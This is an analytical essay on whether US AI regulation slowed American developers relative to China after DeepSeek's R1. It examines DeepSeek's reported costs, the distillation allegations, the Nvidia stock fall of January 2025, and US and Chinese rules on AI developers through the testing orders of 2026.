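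Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, agreed that V3 was not out of the ordinary. According to Sun and Mackenzie, he said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that the reports of DeepSeek's cost were "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", because the company "seems to have only reported the cost of the final training round". This was a fair criticism of the commentary, though DeepSeek's own paper had already said that its figure covered only that round. Hassabis added that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" and that Google's Gemini models were more efficient. He gave no figures, so nobody outside Google could check this, and he had an obvious interest in saying it.

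By 2025, cheap final training runs had become normal in both the US and China, which supports him and Amodei on the general trend. OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss that year, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists its training at 2.1 million H100 hours, fewer than V3 took.

The first half of premise 2 is therefore true in a limited sense, since V3 and R1 were cheap to train once DeepSeek knew how. The second half does not follow. Amodei argued that companies spend their efficiency gains on better models because a more capable model is worth so much. A company with a hundred times the money can use the same methods to train a far larger model. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang, also thought chips still mattered. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, he said in 2024, "Money has never been the problem for us", and named the American ban on shipping advanced chips as the real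 problem.

Falling costs make it easier to catch up with a leading developer. If a given ability becomes four to six times cheaper each year, many companies can match today's $100 million model for $3 million to $6 million in two years. This is a good reason to expect a lead in any particular ability to be short, but it would be just as short if the leader faced no rules. The trend is also no evidence that American rules held American developers back, because they followed the same trend while the Biden order was in force.

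### Distillation

DeepSeek's competitors had another explanation for its low costs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data, and it began an investigation with Microsoft. If DeepSeek trained its models on answers from OpenAI's models, the $5.87 million leaves out the part of the cost that OpenAI bore.

Several people repeated the charge but offered little evidence for it. Hassabis said DeepSeek seemed to have relied on "some Western models to distill from," but Sun and Mackenzie noted that he gave no specifics. Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's data "seems to be" from OpenAI's models but did not explain why they thought so. Amodei, who had as much reason as anyone to make the charge, declined to take a position.

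DeepSeek answered in the Nature supplement that September. It said it had trained V3's base version only on ordinary web pages and electronic books, without adding text it had generated for the purpose. It admitted that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the model might have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. It said it had not deliberately included such material in the last phase of that training. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek also said R1 did not depend on rivals' outputs.

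This reply's claim about the base version is plausible. By 2024 the web contained a lot of text from ChatGPT, and any company that collected web pages would have picked some of it up. But the statement about web pages and books covers only the first and largest stage of training, not the worked examples DeepSeek later used to teach V3 to behave as an assistant. DeepSeek reused some of those examples for R1.

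Distillation is a weaker explanation for R1's reasoning. OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but hid the reasoning steps, which would have been the most useful material to copy. DeepSeek said the base model's training text ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first o1 models. R1-Zero then learned to reason by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek could still have used o1's answers to choose problems or check solutions, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

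The most detailed allegation concerns later events. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek and said that many of those were aimed at Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones could noticeably affect a model. Anthropic's account makes it easier to believe that DeepSeek would have copied from OpenAI in 2024 if it could, but it is not evidence that R1 was a copy. Anthropic, like OpenAI, was also describing a competitor's conduct from records that only it could see.

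## What the stock market fall of 27 January 2025 showed

Nvidia's shares closed at $118.42 on Monday 27 January 2025, down $24.20, or 17 percent, from the previous Friday. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, put the loss in market value at $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore gave $589 billion, probably because it used a slightly different share count. The previous record was $279 billion, set by Nvidia in September 2024. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) put the combined loss of chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI at more than $1 trillion.

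Sacks blamed the Biden order while the shares were still falling, and the size of the loss made it seem that investors agreed American AI was in trouble. We can judge whether they did by looking at which shares they sold.

### Which shares fell and which rose

The figures below come from Carew and colleagues, from Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025) and, for Amazon, from Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

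| Company | Main connection with AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Equips data centres | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Sells electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Sells electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Designs chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Designs chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Designs chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Rents out computing | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | Develops models, rents out computing | −4.2% |
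| Microsoft | Backs OpenAI, rents out computing | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Backs Anthropic, rents out computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Develops models | +1.9% |
| Apple | Puts AI into phones and computers | +3.3% |

Shares in 351 of the S&P 500 companies rose that day, and the Dow Jones average gained 0.7 percent, according to an Associated Press report in the Milwaukee Independent. The S&P 500 index still fell 1.5 percent because it gives more weight to bigger companies, and Nvidia, whose shares fell, was among the biggest.

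Investors also distinguished between power companies. Vistra and Constellation, whose shares had soared on the expectation that data centres would need enormous amounts of electricity, fell the most. Southern, Duke and American Electric Power rose. State regulators largely set the prices these traditional utilities charge, so they had less to lose from a smaller data centre boom.

McKenna (2025) reported in *Why DeepSeek is great news for Microsoft and software stocks* that shares in business software companies such as Salesforce, ServiceNow and HubSpot, which build AI into their products, rose sharply that week. These companies pay for AI models, so a price war among developers lowers their costs.

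### The case for selling and the reply

If DeepSeek could match o1 after a $5.6 million training run, American companies might need fewer chips. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that a cheaper way of making AI could mean "less demand for chips", less new power production and fewer large data centres. Nvidia's shares had risen 171 percent in 2024 and traded at 56 times earnings, a price that made sense only if sales kept growing fast.

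Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied the same day with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient, according to Fortune (2025). The nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile in more places.

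The disagreement comes down to how strongly use responds to price. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for each task, and its price, by a factor of $k$. Let $\varepsilon$, the elasticity of demand, be the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1 percent. If $\varepsilon$ is constant, total demand for computing changes from $D_0$ to $D_1$, where

$$\frac{D_1}{D_0} = k^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

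If tasks become ten times cheaper, total demand falls by about two-thirds when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and roughly triples when $\varepsilon$ is 1.5. Nobody knew the elasticity in January 2025, so both the sellers and Nadella were guessing, and Nadella's company was spending heavily on AI and needed the optimistic guess to be right. Brian Colello of Morningstar doubted that Nvidia's sales would suffer because companies already wanted more AI chips than Nvidia and its competitors could supply. A developer that needed fewer chips per model would probably still buy all it could get.

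### Why the fall came a week late

The cost figure that alarmed investors was a month old. R1 came out on 20 January, a public holiday when American markets were closed, and investors then had four trading days to react before the weekend. AI shares instead rallied on Wednesday 22 January, after Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. On Friday Meta said it would raise its spending by about half, to as much as $65 billion, and its shares reached a record high.

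By Monday, far more people had heard of DeepSeek. Zhao's *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025) reports that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped when R1 came out and peaked on 28 January. Taboga thinks prices moved late because investors were waiting for outside analyses of the model and evidence that people were using it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) treats 27 January as a separate event from the release and labels it "market recognition".

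The app's popularity was new information, but topping a chart of free apps is not evidence of how many chips a model needs. The best explanation is that few investors had read the technical papers containing the important facts. Some investors still misunderstood the model on the day of the fall. Daniel Morgan, whose firm owned almost a million Nvidia shares, told Reuters that the sell-off was an over-reaction because DeepSeek's model was meant for phones and PCs rather than data centres, but the full R1 is far too large for a phone.

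### Event studies

An event study tries to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves share prices. Zhao took the six trading days from 21 to 28 January and predicted how each share would normally have moved, given the returns on the whole market, on small companies compared with large ones, and on cheap shares compared with expensive ones. The sum of the daily differences is the cumulative abnormal return:

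$$\text{CAR}_i = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \left( R_{i,t} - \hat{R}_{i,t} \right)$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the actual return of company $i$ on day $t$ and $\hat{R}_{i,t}$ is the predicted return. Zhao excluded the companies that supply AI and divided the rest by how often their managers and analysts had mentioned generative AI in earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. Companies where it was mentioned more gained 1.2 percent relative to the others. Zhao valued the gain at about $200 billion across 733 companies, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. The difference did not reverse over the following month, and Zhao found no such difference when running the same test on the days before the release.

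AI suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent. This group includes Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Apple, Tesla, Nvidia and every company in two hardware industries, so the average can't show how AI developers did on their own. Zhao marked the paper as preliminary.

Taboga made no such adjustment and warned that the raw price changes don't isolate DeepSeek's effect, partly because many companies were reporting their earnings at the time. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, used 47 releases to extend an earlier study of how bond yields move around the release of AI models. His results for shares were too noisy to rely on. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-term interest rates typically rose by about 0.1 percentage points for open-weight models and fell by about as much for closed ones. On 27 January the ten-year rate fell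 by 0.1 points instead of rising as it usually did for an open-weight model, probably because frightened investors were moving their money into bonds. Among open-weight models, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between Chinese releases and others.

### What happened to chip demand

Nvidia's shares rose 8.8 percent on Tuesday to $128.86, according to *Stock Market Update* (2025). This recovered 43 percent of Monday's loss. ClickOrlando's *Stock market today* (2025) reported that the S&P 500 regained more than half of its loss.

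The largest buyers of chips did not cut their spending plans. In February Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion on equipment during the year, and Meta had announced its $65 billion plan after R1 came out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said investors had got it wrong in the DeepSeek selloff (Nolan, 2025). On 26 February Nvidia announced record annual revenue of $130.5 billion, and Huang described demand for its newest chips as "extraordinary" (Fortune, 2025). The revenue figure is little evidence of R1's effect, because Nvidia's financial year had ended on 26 January, the day before the fall.

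Nvidia's later results are a better test than the market's fall. Taboga reports that the company's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. In November 2026 it was $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year before, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. That is almost as much as Nvidia took in during the whole year before the fall.

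Use of AI also grew quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers reach many companies' models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. Models also became much more capable over those 18 months, and people would have used them more even at the old prices, so Taboga goes a little too far in calling this growth the Jevons paradox in practice. Still, the figures show that the predicted slump in chip sales never came.

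The decision to sell may have been reasonable. A share price reflects what a company would be worth in different possible futures, weighted by how likely investors think each one is. Nvidia's shares would fall 17 percent if investors became 34 percentage points more confident that the company would be worth half as much. That was probably too large a shift, but later sales figures alone can't prove it.

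### What investors would have sold if they had blamed regulation

Suppose investors had concluded on 27 January that American rules were harming American AI developers. A standard formula for the price of a share shows what should have followed:

$$P = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

$D$ is the money a company will pay its shareholders next year, $g$ is the rate at which that payment grows, and $r$ is the yearly return investors demand. Rules that slow a developer reduce $g$. Uncertainty about future rules can raise $r$. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025) found this effect among companies exposed to AI. Either change lowers the price. If investors demand an 8 percent return, cutting growth from 4 to 3.8 percent a year lowers the price by almost 5 percent.

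Shares in the companies that make AI models should therefore have fallen. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, but Alphabet and Meta, which developed their own models, were, as were Microsoft and Amazon, which had invested in other developers. The table compares this prediction with that of the chip explanation.

| Companies | If investors expected lower chip demand | If investors blamed American rules | What happened |
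|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Large fall | Fall, because customers grow more slowly | Nvidia, Broadcom and Marvell fell 17 to 19% |
| Power and data centre suppliers | Large fall | Fall, for the same reason | Vistra, Constellation and Vertiv fell 21 to 30% |
| Developers and their backers | Mixed, with cheaper computing but more competition | Fall | Between −4.2% (Alphabet) and +1.9% (Meta) |
| Companies that mainly use AI | Rise | Little change or a fall | Apple and several software companies rose |

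The fall in chip and power shares fits both explanations, cheaper AI and harmful regulation. Chipmakers' larger percentage falls don't help distinguish them, since Nvidia depends on AI far more than Alphabet does. The direction of the other movements is more informative. Shares in Meta, which develops large models in the United States, rose that day, though news that American developers were in trouble should have lowered them. Companies that use AI also gained, both on the day and in Zhao's longer window. These gains are easy to explain by cheaper AI but not by harmful regulation.

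The timing fits no better. Yanhui Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that some companies' shares move with a type of AI news that peaks around new laws and executive orders, and do relatively well when that news increases. Shen interprets this as investors welcoming clarity about policy. But there was no such news on 27 January. Trump had revoked the Biden order a week earlier. An investor who became convinced that the order had been slowing American companies would therefore have expected them to speed up, and would have had a reason to buy their shares.

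Alphabet and Microsoft both fell, which weakens one possible defense of Sacks, that Meta rose because investors were relieved that R1 had made new rules less likely. The same relief should have lifted all three stocks. None of the investors and analysts quoted by Carew and colleagues or by Hansen and Alpert mentioned rules on American developers.

The fall does not support the claim that regulation imposed a cost, though it cannot rule out a small one. Meta may have gained more from cheaper AI than it lost from any rules, and the two companies with the most at stake were privately owned, so they had no publicly traded shares.

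The market reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 looked a little more like the pattern that harmful rules would produce. Between 15 and 17 July, Alphabet fell 6.5 percent and Meta 5.2 percent, both more than Nvidia's 4.6 percent. By then traders could bet on the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic through thinly traded contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges, and these contracts fell 5.0 and 1.8 percent respectively. But the heaviest losses that Taboga recorded were in China, where Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, fell 35.1 percent and MiniMax 17.1 percent. A war involving the United States and Iran was escalating again and chip shares were already falling, so no single cause explains all these movements. Taboga attributes the Chinese losses to competition from K3, a new and similar product at a similar price, and American regulation could hardly have caused them.

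## The rules AI developers faced in the United States and in China

Sacks's post claimed that the Biden order had held back American AI companies (premise 3) and that China had not held back its own (premise 4). That week's share prices gave little support to either claim. The rules and what officials did with them are better evidence.

### What the Biden order made developers report

Section 4.2 of Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) sets out the duties of AI developers. It covers companies that were building, or planned to build, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could do serious harm if misused. These companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, who held the trained parameters, and how they protected both from intruders. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a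 model behave harmfully, and what they had done in response to those results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to hand over results only from tests they had already run on certain dangers, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself.

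The order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, until the Commerce Department set other thresholds. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. Training V3 took about a thirtieth as many operations, so at DeepSeek's own prices a run large enough to be covered would have cost about $170 million, too much for a small start-up to reach the threshold by accident.

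Section 4.2 required developers to send information, but they could go ahead without waiting for a reply. It gave no official the power to stop a training run or block a release.

Critics of Biden's policy tended to misdescribe or leave out two other parts of the order. Rampell accused the administration of trying to limit open models, but the order's only instruction on open models was for Commerce to consult the public and report to the president on their risks and benefits. Biden also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Those rules would have burdened the cloud companies, but they were meant to expose foreign developers, including Chinese ones.

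### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed

Commerce first collected the information through a compulsory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to the companies it thought were developing such models. On 11 September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

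Under the proposal, a company would email the Commerce Department every quarter if it was doing a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Commerce would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped doing such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

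Commerce estimated that compliance would take all the new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two or three full-time employees. It thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would have needed about 333 hours, or eight weeks of one person's time. At an assumed $300 an hour, the whole industry would have paid $1.5 million a year, about a quarter of the price of V3's final training run. An agency has a reason to underestimate the cost of its own rule, but even ten times that amount would have been a very small expense for companies of this size.

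More than ten months after Biden signed the order, Commerce wrote that the reporting threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". Few if any finished models were large enough to trigger it, so companies mostly had to report plans and computing clusters.

Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024 but had not made it final when Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, so the quarterly schedule never took effect. The revocation immediately halted the requirements on developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The Defense Production Act, which both the order and the proposal relied on, remains available for a later president to use in the same way.

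### Voluntary testing and the release of o1

Government scientists did examine American models before release in 2024, but by agreement with the companies. On 29 August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

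OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, two weeks after signing. The full o1 followed on 5 December, and the updated version that DeepSeek compared with R1 came twelve days later. Between the preview and the full release, the American institute and its British counterpart tested o1 on hacking, biology and software development. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that it solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35 percent for the best older model, and otherwise performed mostly on a par with the older models.

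The testers had no say over the launch. They shared their findings with OpenAI beforehand, but in their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. The institutes ran their tests, fixed faults in their own set-up and reran them within what they called a limited period, and wrote that more time would have allowed clearer conclusions. This suggests that they were working to OpenAI's timetable. NIST does not mention any postponement of the launch.

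This history counts against premise 3. OpenAI released o1, the model that R1 matched, after government scientists had tested it and while the Biden order was in force. If Sacks was right that the order hamstrung American companies, the harm must have fallen on something other than o1, the most important American release of the period.

### California's vetoed bill

California came closer than the federal government to adopting a rule that could have kept a model off the market. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to developers of models above certain levels of computing power and cost.

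Most of the bill's duties began before training. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, with outside auditors checking its work, according to a summary by the California State Assembly. A developer could not have offered a model for commercial or public use if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", according to the National Law Review. Critical harms included mass-casualty weapons and attacks on essential infrastructure.

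Even this bill would not have required government approval. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state attorney general could have sued if things went wrong. A fair objection to the bill is that the threat of a lawsuit can still delay a release, because lawyers will want more testing when nobody has settled what counts as an unreasonable risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so it never applied to any of the models that R1 caught up with. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Silicon Valley had also opposed the bill, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*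 (2024).

### Whether expected rules slowed American developers

A defender of Sacks can accept all of this and answer that companies respond to the rules they expect as well as current ones. A company that begins a large project in early 2024 will sell the result in 2025 or 2026, so it has to guess what the law will be by then.

The Biden order gave real grounds for concern. It directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and it directed officials to work towards making AI safety guidelines compulsory for critical infrastructure. Commerce could change the thresholds, and its proposed rule allowed it to ask about topics beyond those listed. SB 1047 then got as far as the governor's desk. The state bills that worried Thierer followed,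 in at least 48 states by late April 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gives that count, also reports the common complaint that new rules burden small companies most.

If a developer in 2024 saw a one-in-four chance that the government would soon delay every new model by four months, its expected delay was one month per model. That made its project worth a little less, so it might have hired fewer people or started with a smaller training run. A list of delayed releases would not include these cutbacks, so it is unfair to demand that Sacks name a delayed release.

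But the industry's spending is evidence against such caution. Nvidia earned a record $130.5 billion in revenue in the financial year that ended six days after the revocation. Its customers, not all of them American, bought more AI chips than ever while the order was in force and while California was debating SB 1047. They might have bought even more without the threat of regulation, but fear of future rules probably did not hold the industry back much.

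The count of state bills also overstates the threat, because it includes commemorative resolutions and proposals to set up study groups. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as parts of spending and defence acts. None of those laws created broad powers over the development of AI.

Since R1's release, two states have passed laws on frontier models. Newsom signed California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

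### What China required

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the government issued in July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, enforces them. Chatbot output must reflect "core socialist values". Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. In practice, this category includes almost any service open to the public.

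On paper this looks like light regulation. China had created its algorithm registry in 2022 for the systems that recommend videos and news, and companies could file up to ten working days after launching a service. For generative AI the regulator built a second and much tougher procedure on top of the first without announcing it. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced it together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. For a public chatbot it usually went like this:

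1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. It then begins the second registration, for large generative models. The lawyers disagreed about whether the company or the regulator starts this step.
3. The company submits a security self-assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. It opens accounts for the provincial branch of the regulator, so that officials or their contractors can question the model before the public can.
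5. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, for as many rounds as it takes.
6. The regulator adds the service to a public list, and afterwards stays in touch with the company about what the model is saying.

The thousands of test questions cover politically and socially sensitive subjects, from inciting people to subvert the state to age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly" (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). Companies have to screen their training data in a similar way. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that some companies waited several months for an answer in the early days. Others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial uses of the technology.

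The regulator publishes only its approvals, so nobody outside it knows how many services it has held up. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and try again, but that some might keep doing this for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36kr counted 305 large models in the country, of which about 45 percent had registered. The rest had not necessarily been held up, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

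### Registration or licence

Two scholars of Chinese technology policy disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, has written that many companies now need no licence before launching and only have to register their security assessments with the regulator's local office. Sheehan concluded that officials had made registration close to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model.

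The difference matters for premise 4 because a registry would be comparable to the Biden order's reporting requirement, while a licence would be much stricter than any rule American developers faced.

For public chatbots, Bit Wise's evidence favours Sheehan. Officials test the product before its launch and can keep it offline until they are satisfied with the results, so the process works like a licence even if the law does not call it one. Sheehan commented on a draft of the article, so it is not a fully independent check on his view. Zhang's description fits the ordinary algorithm registry and the wording of the measures, and it may also fit some companies' experience. Several lawyers said that procedures changed from month to month and that one company's treatment did not reliably predict another's.

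DeepSeek's app was the kind of public service that Article 17 covers, and these rules are meant to produce the censorship that Thierer complained of in R1. DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online in November 2024 and released the finished model two months later. OpenAI took twelve weeks to get from o1-preview to o1. Neither interval suggests a long wait for officials, though DeepSeek has not explained how it spent those two months.

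The table compares the two countries' rules as they stood when R1 came out, just before Trump revoked the Biden order.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule for developers | Section 4.2 of the Biden order | The 2023 measures on generative AI |
| Who had to comply | Companies training or planning models above 10^26 operations, at most about 15 | Anyone offering generative AI to the Chinese public |
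| What they had to provide | Training plans, security measures, results of safety tests | Self-assessment, keyword lists, test questions, accounts for officials |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary | Compulsory for public services |
| Official power to keep a product offline | None | Yes, in practice |
| Main subject | Weapons, hacking, loss of control | Political content |
| Known cost | Estimated at 5,000 hours a year for all companies | Waits of several months for some companies |

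Sacks's "Obviously not" was therefore wrong about the overall burden, which had been heavier for Chinese developers than for their American competitors for well over a year. He was right in a narrower sense, because China did not make its developers report whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Chinese companies had made only voluntary promises about those dangers. According to a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, sixteen of them announced safety commitments around the time of R1's release, similar to those companies from other countries had made at a summit in Seoul the previous May.

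### Sheehan's argument that China caught up under heavy regulation

Sheehan reached the opposite conclusion to Sacks. In a June 2026 defence of Trump's new order on voluntary testing, he pointed out that China had had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years. When the 2023 measures took effect, China's best models were far behind the American ones and seemed likely to fall further back. Over the next two years they largely caught up.

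He thinks access to capital, researchers and computing power matters far more than policy, which he says gets so much attention because governments can control it. He does not claim that the rules helped. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build on a large scale. Similarly, he argues that US companies regained some of their lead in the year before he wrote because they had more money and chips.

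Part of his explanation does concern how China regulated. It issued narrow rules quickly, one problem at a time, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to write. Officials who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with developers, which made enforcement faster and more reasonable. The rise in generative AI filings on the register, from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024 according to the Carnegie paper, supports his claim about speed.

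R1's release refutes the claim that a country that regulates its AI companies must lose ground, because one counterexample is enough. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that rules slow developers down. The lag between American and Chinese models fell from 14 months in May 2024 to between one and four months in January 2025. If Chinese rules had delayed DeepSeek by two months, R1 could have appeared in November 2024 without them, before the full o1, but observers who saw only the January release would not have known about the delay. The shrinking lag shows that other factors sped up Chinese developers more than the rules slowed them, but it does not show how large the rules' effect was.

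The timing is also a problem, because an opponent of regulation could reasonably say that China caught up when it began to deregulate. In the Carnegie paper, which comes from Sheehan's own institution, late 2022 to early 2025 is the "Catch-Up Era" of Chinese AI policy, when the government loosened its control because ChatGPT had shown how far behind the country was and the economy was in trouble. The first draft of the generative AI measures, in April 2023, would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and model outputs, which was effectively impossible. After scholars objected in public and Baidu and other companies lobbied in private, the government softened the final version. It also put off a general law on AI.

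Both descriptions are accurate, because China's rules were getting lighter but were still far heavier than the American ones. Comparing the two countries directly favours Sheehan, while the trend within China gives some support to Thierer and Sacks. The Chinese leadership evidently also believed that strict rules slow progress, since it relaxed them when it wanted to catch up.

The comparison is further limited because the Chinese measures regulate services for the public in China and exempt research and development that stays out of public use there. Officials could have delayed DeepSeek's chatbot, but DeepSeek could train R1 and experiment with it without their approval. The procedure that Bit Wise describes also doesn't cover publishing a model's parameters, and R1's free download was a large part of what alarmed Washington. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its best models on its own servers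 and sells access to them, so a rule that delayed public services would delay nearly everything it earns money from.

Delays also hurt Chinese companies less than they would have hurt American ones. The government's censorship keeps the main Western competitors out of the Chinese market, so a chatbot that launched three months late did not lose users to ChatGPT in the meantime, and its domestic competitors faced the same wait. An American company held back for three months would face foreign competitors at home and abroad. DeepSeek could wait especially easily because a hedge fund financed it and it did not depend on early sales. The companies that gave up on generative AI presumably could not wait as long. Some of them might have built good models, but a study of the firms that succeeded under the rules would leave them out.

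China's experience is useful evidence of how much checks slow developers down, even though the Chinese checks are political. A month spent correcting a model's answers about Tiananmen Square delays its launch as much as a month spent testing for biological weapons risks. Critics of Sheehan's comparison can rightly object that a political examination doesn't have the benefits of safety testing, and Sheehan himself warns against copying Beijing.

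The restrictions most likely to hurt DeepSeek's research came after R1's release and because of it. According to reports cited in the Carnegie paper, officials in Zhejiang province began to screen investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees had to surrender their passports. The government adopted these measures because it had decided DeepSeek was a national asset, and they have little to do with a model's safety or political content.

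## How much delay a government check before release causes

Premise 5 of the argument from R1 is that further rules would delay American developers long enough for them to lose their lead. In 2025 both sides had to guess how long a US government check would take. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back a finished model. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

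### The orders of May and June 2026

Trump's officials began considering checks on models because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and let a small group of companies and institutions use it to repair their systems first. In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to let the government test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the earlier approach of trying to beat China by moving fast without guardrails.

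Officials were also drafting an executive order that would have let developers submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the plan, and that executives were already travelling to Washington for the 21 May signing when Trump cancelled it. Sacks, who had given up his White House post in March, had phoned him that day. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who were both developing advanced models, made similar calls. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Trump said publicly that the United States was leading China in the AI race and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that".

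Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the May draft contained the same assurance, so the change that mattered for delay was the cut from 90 days to 30.

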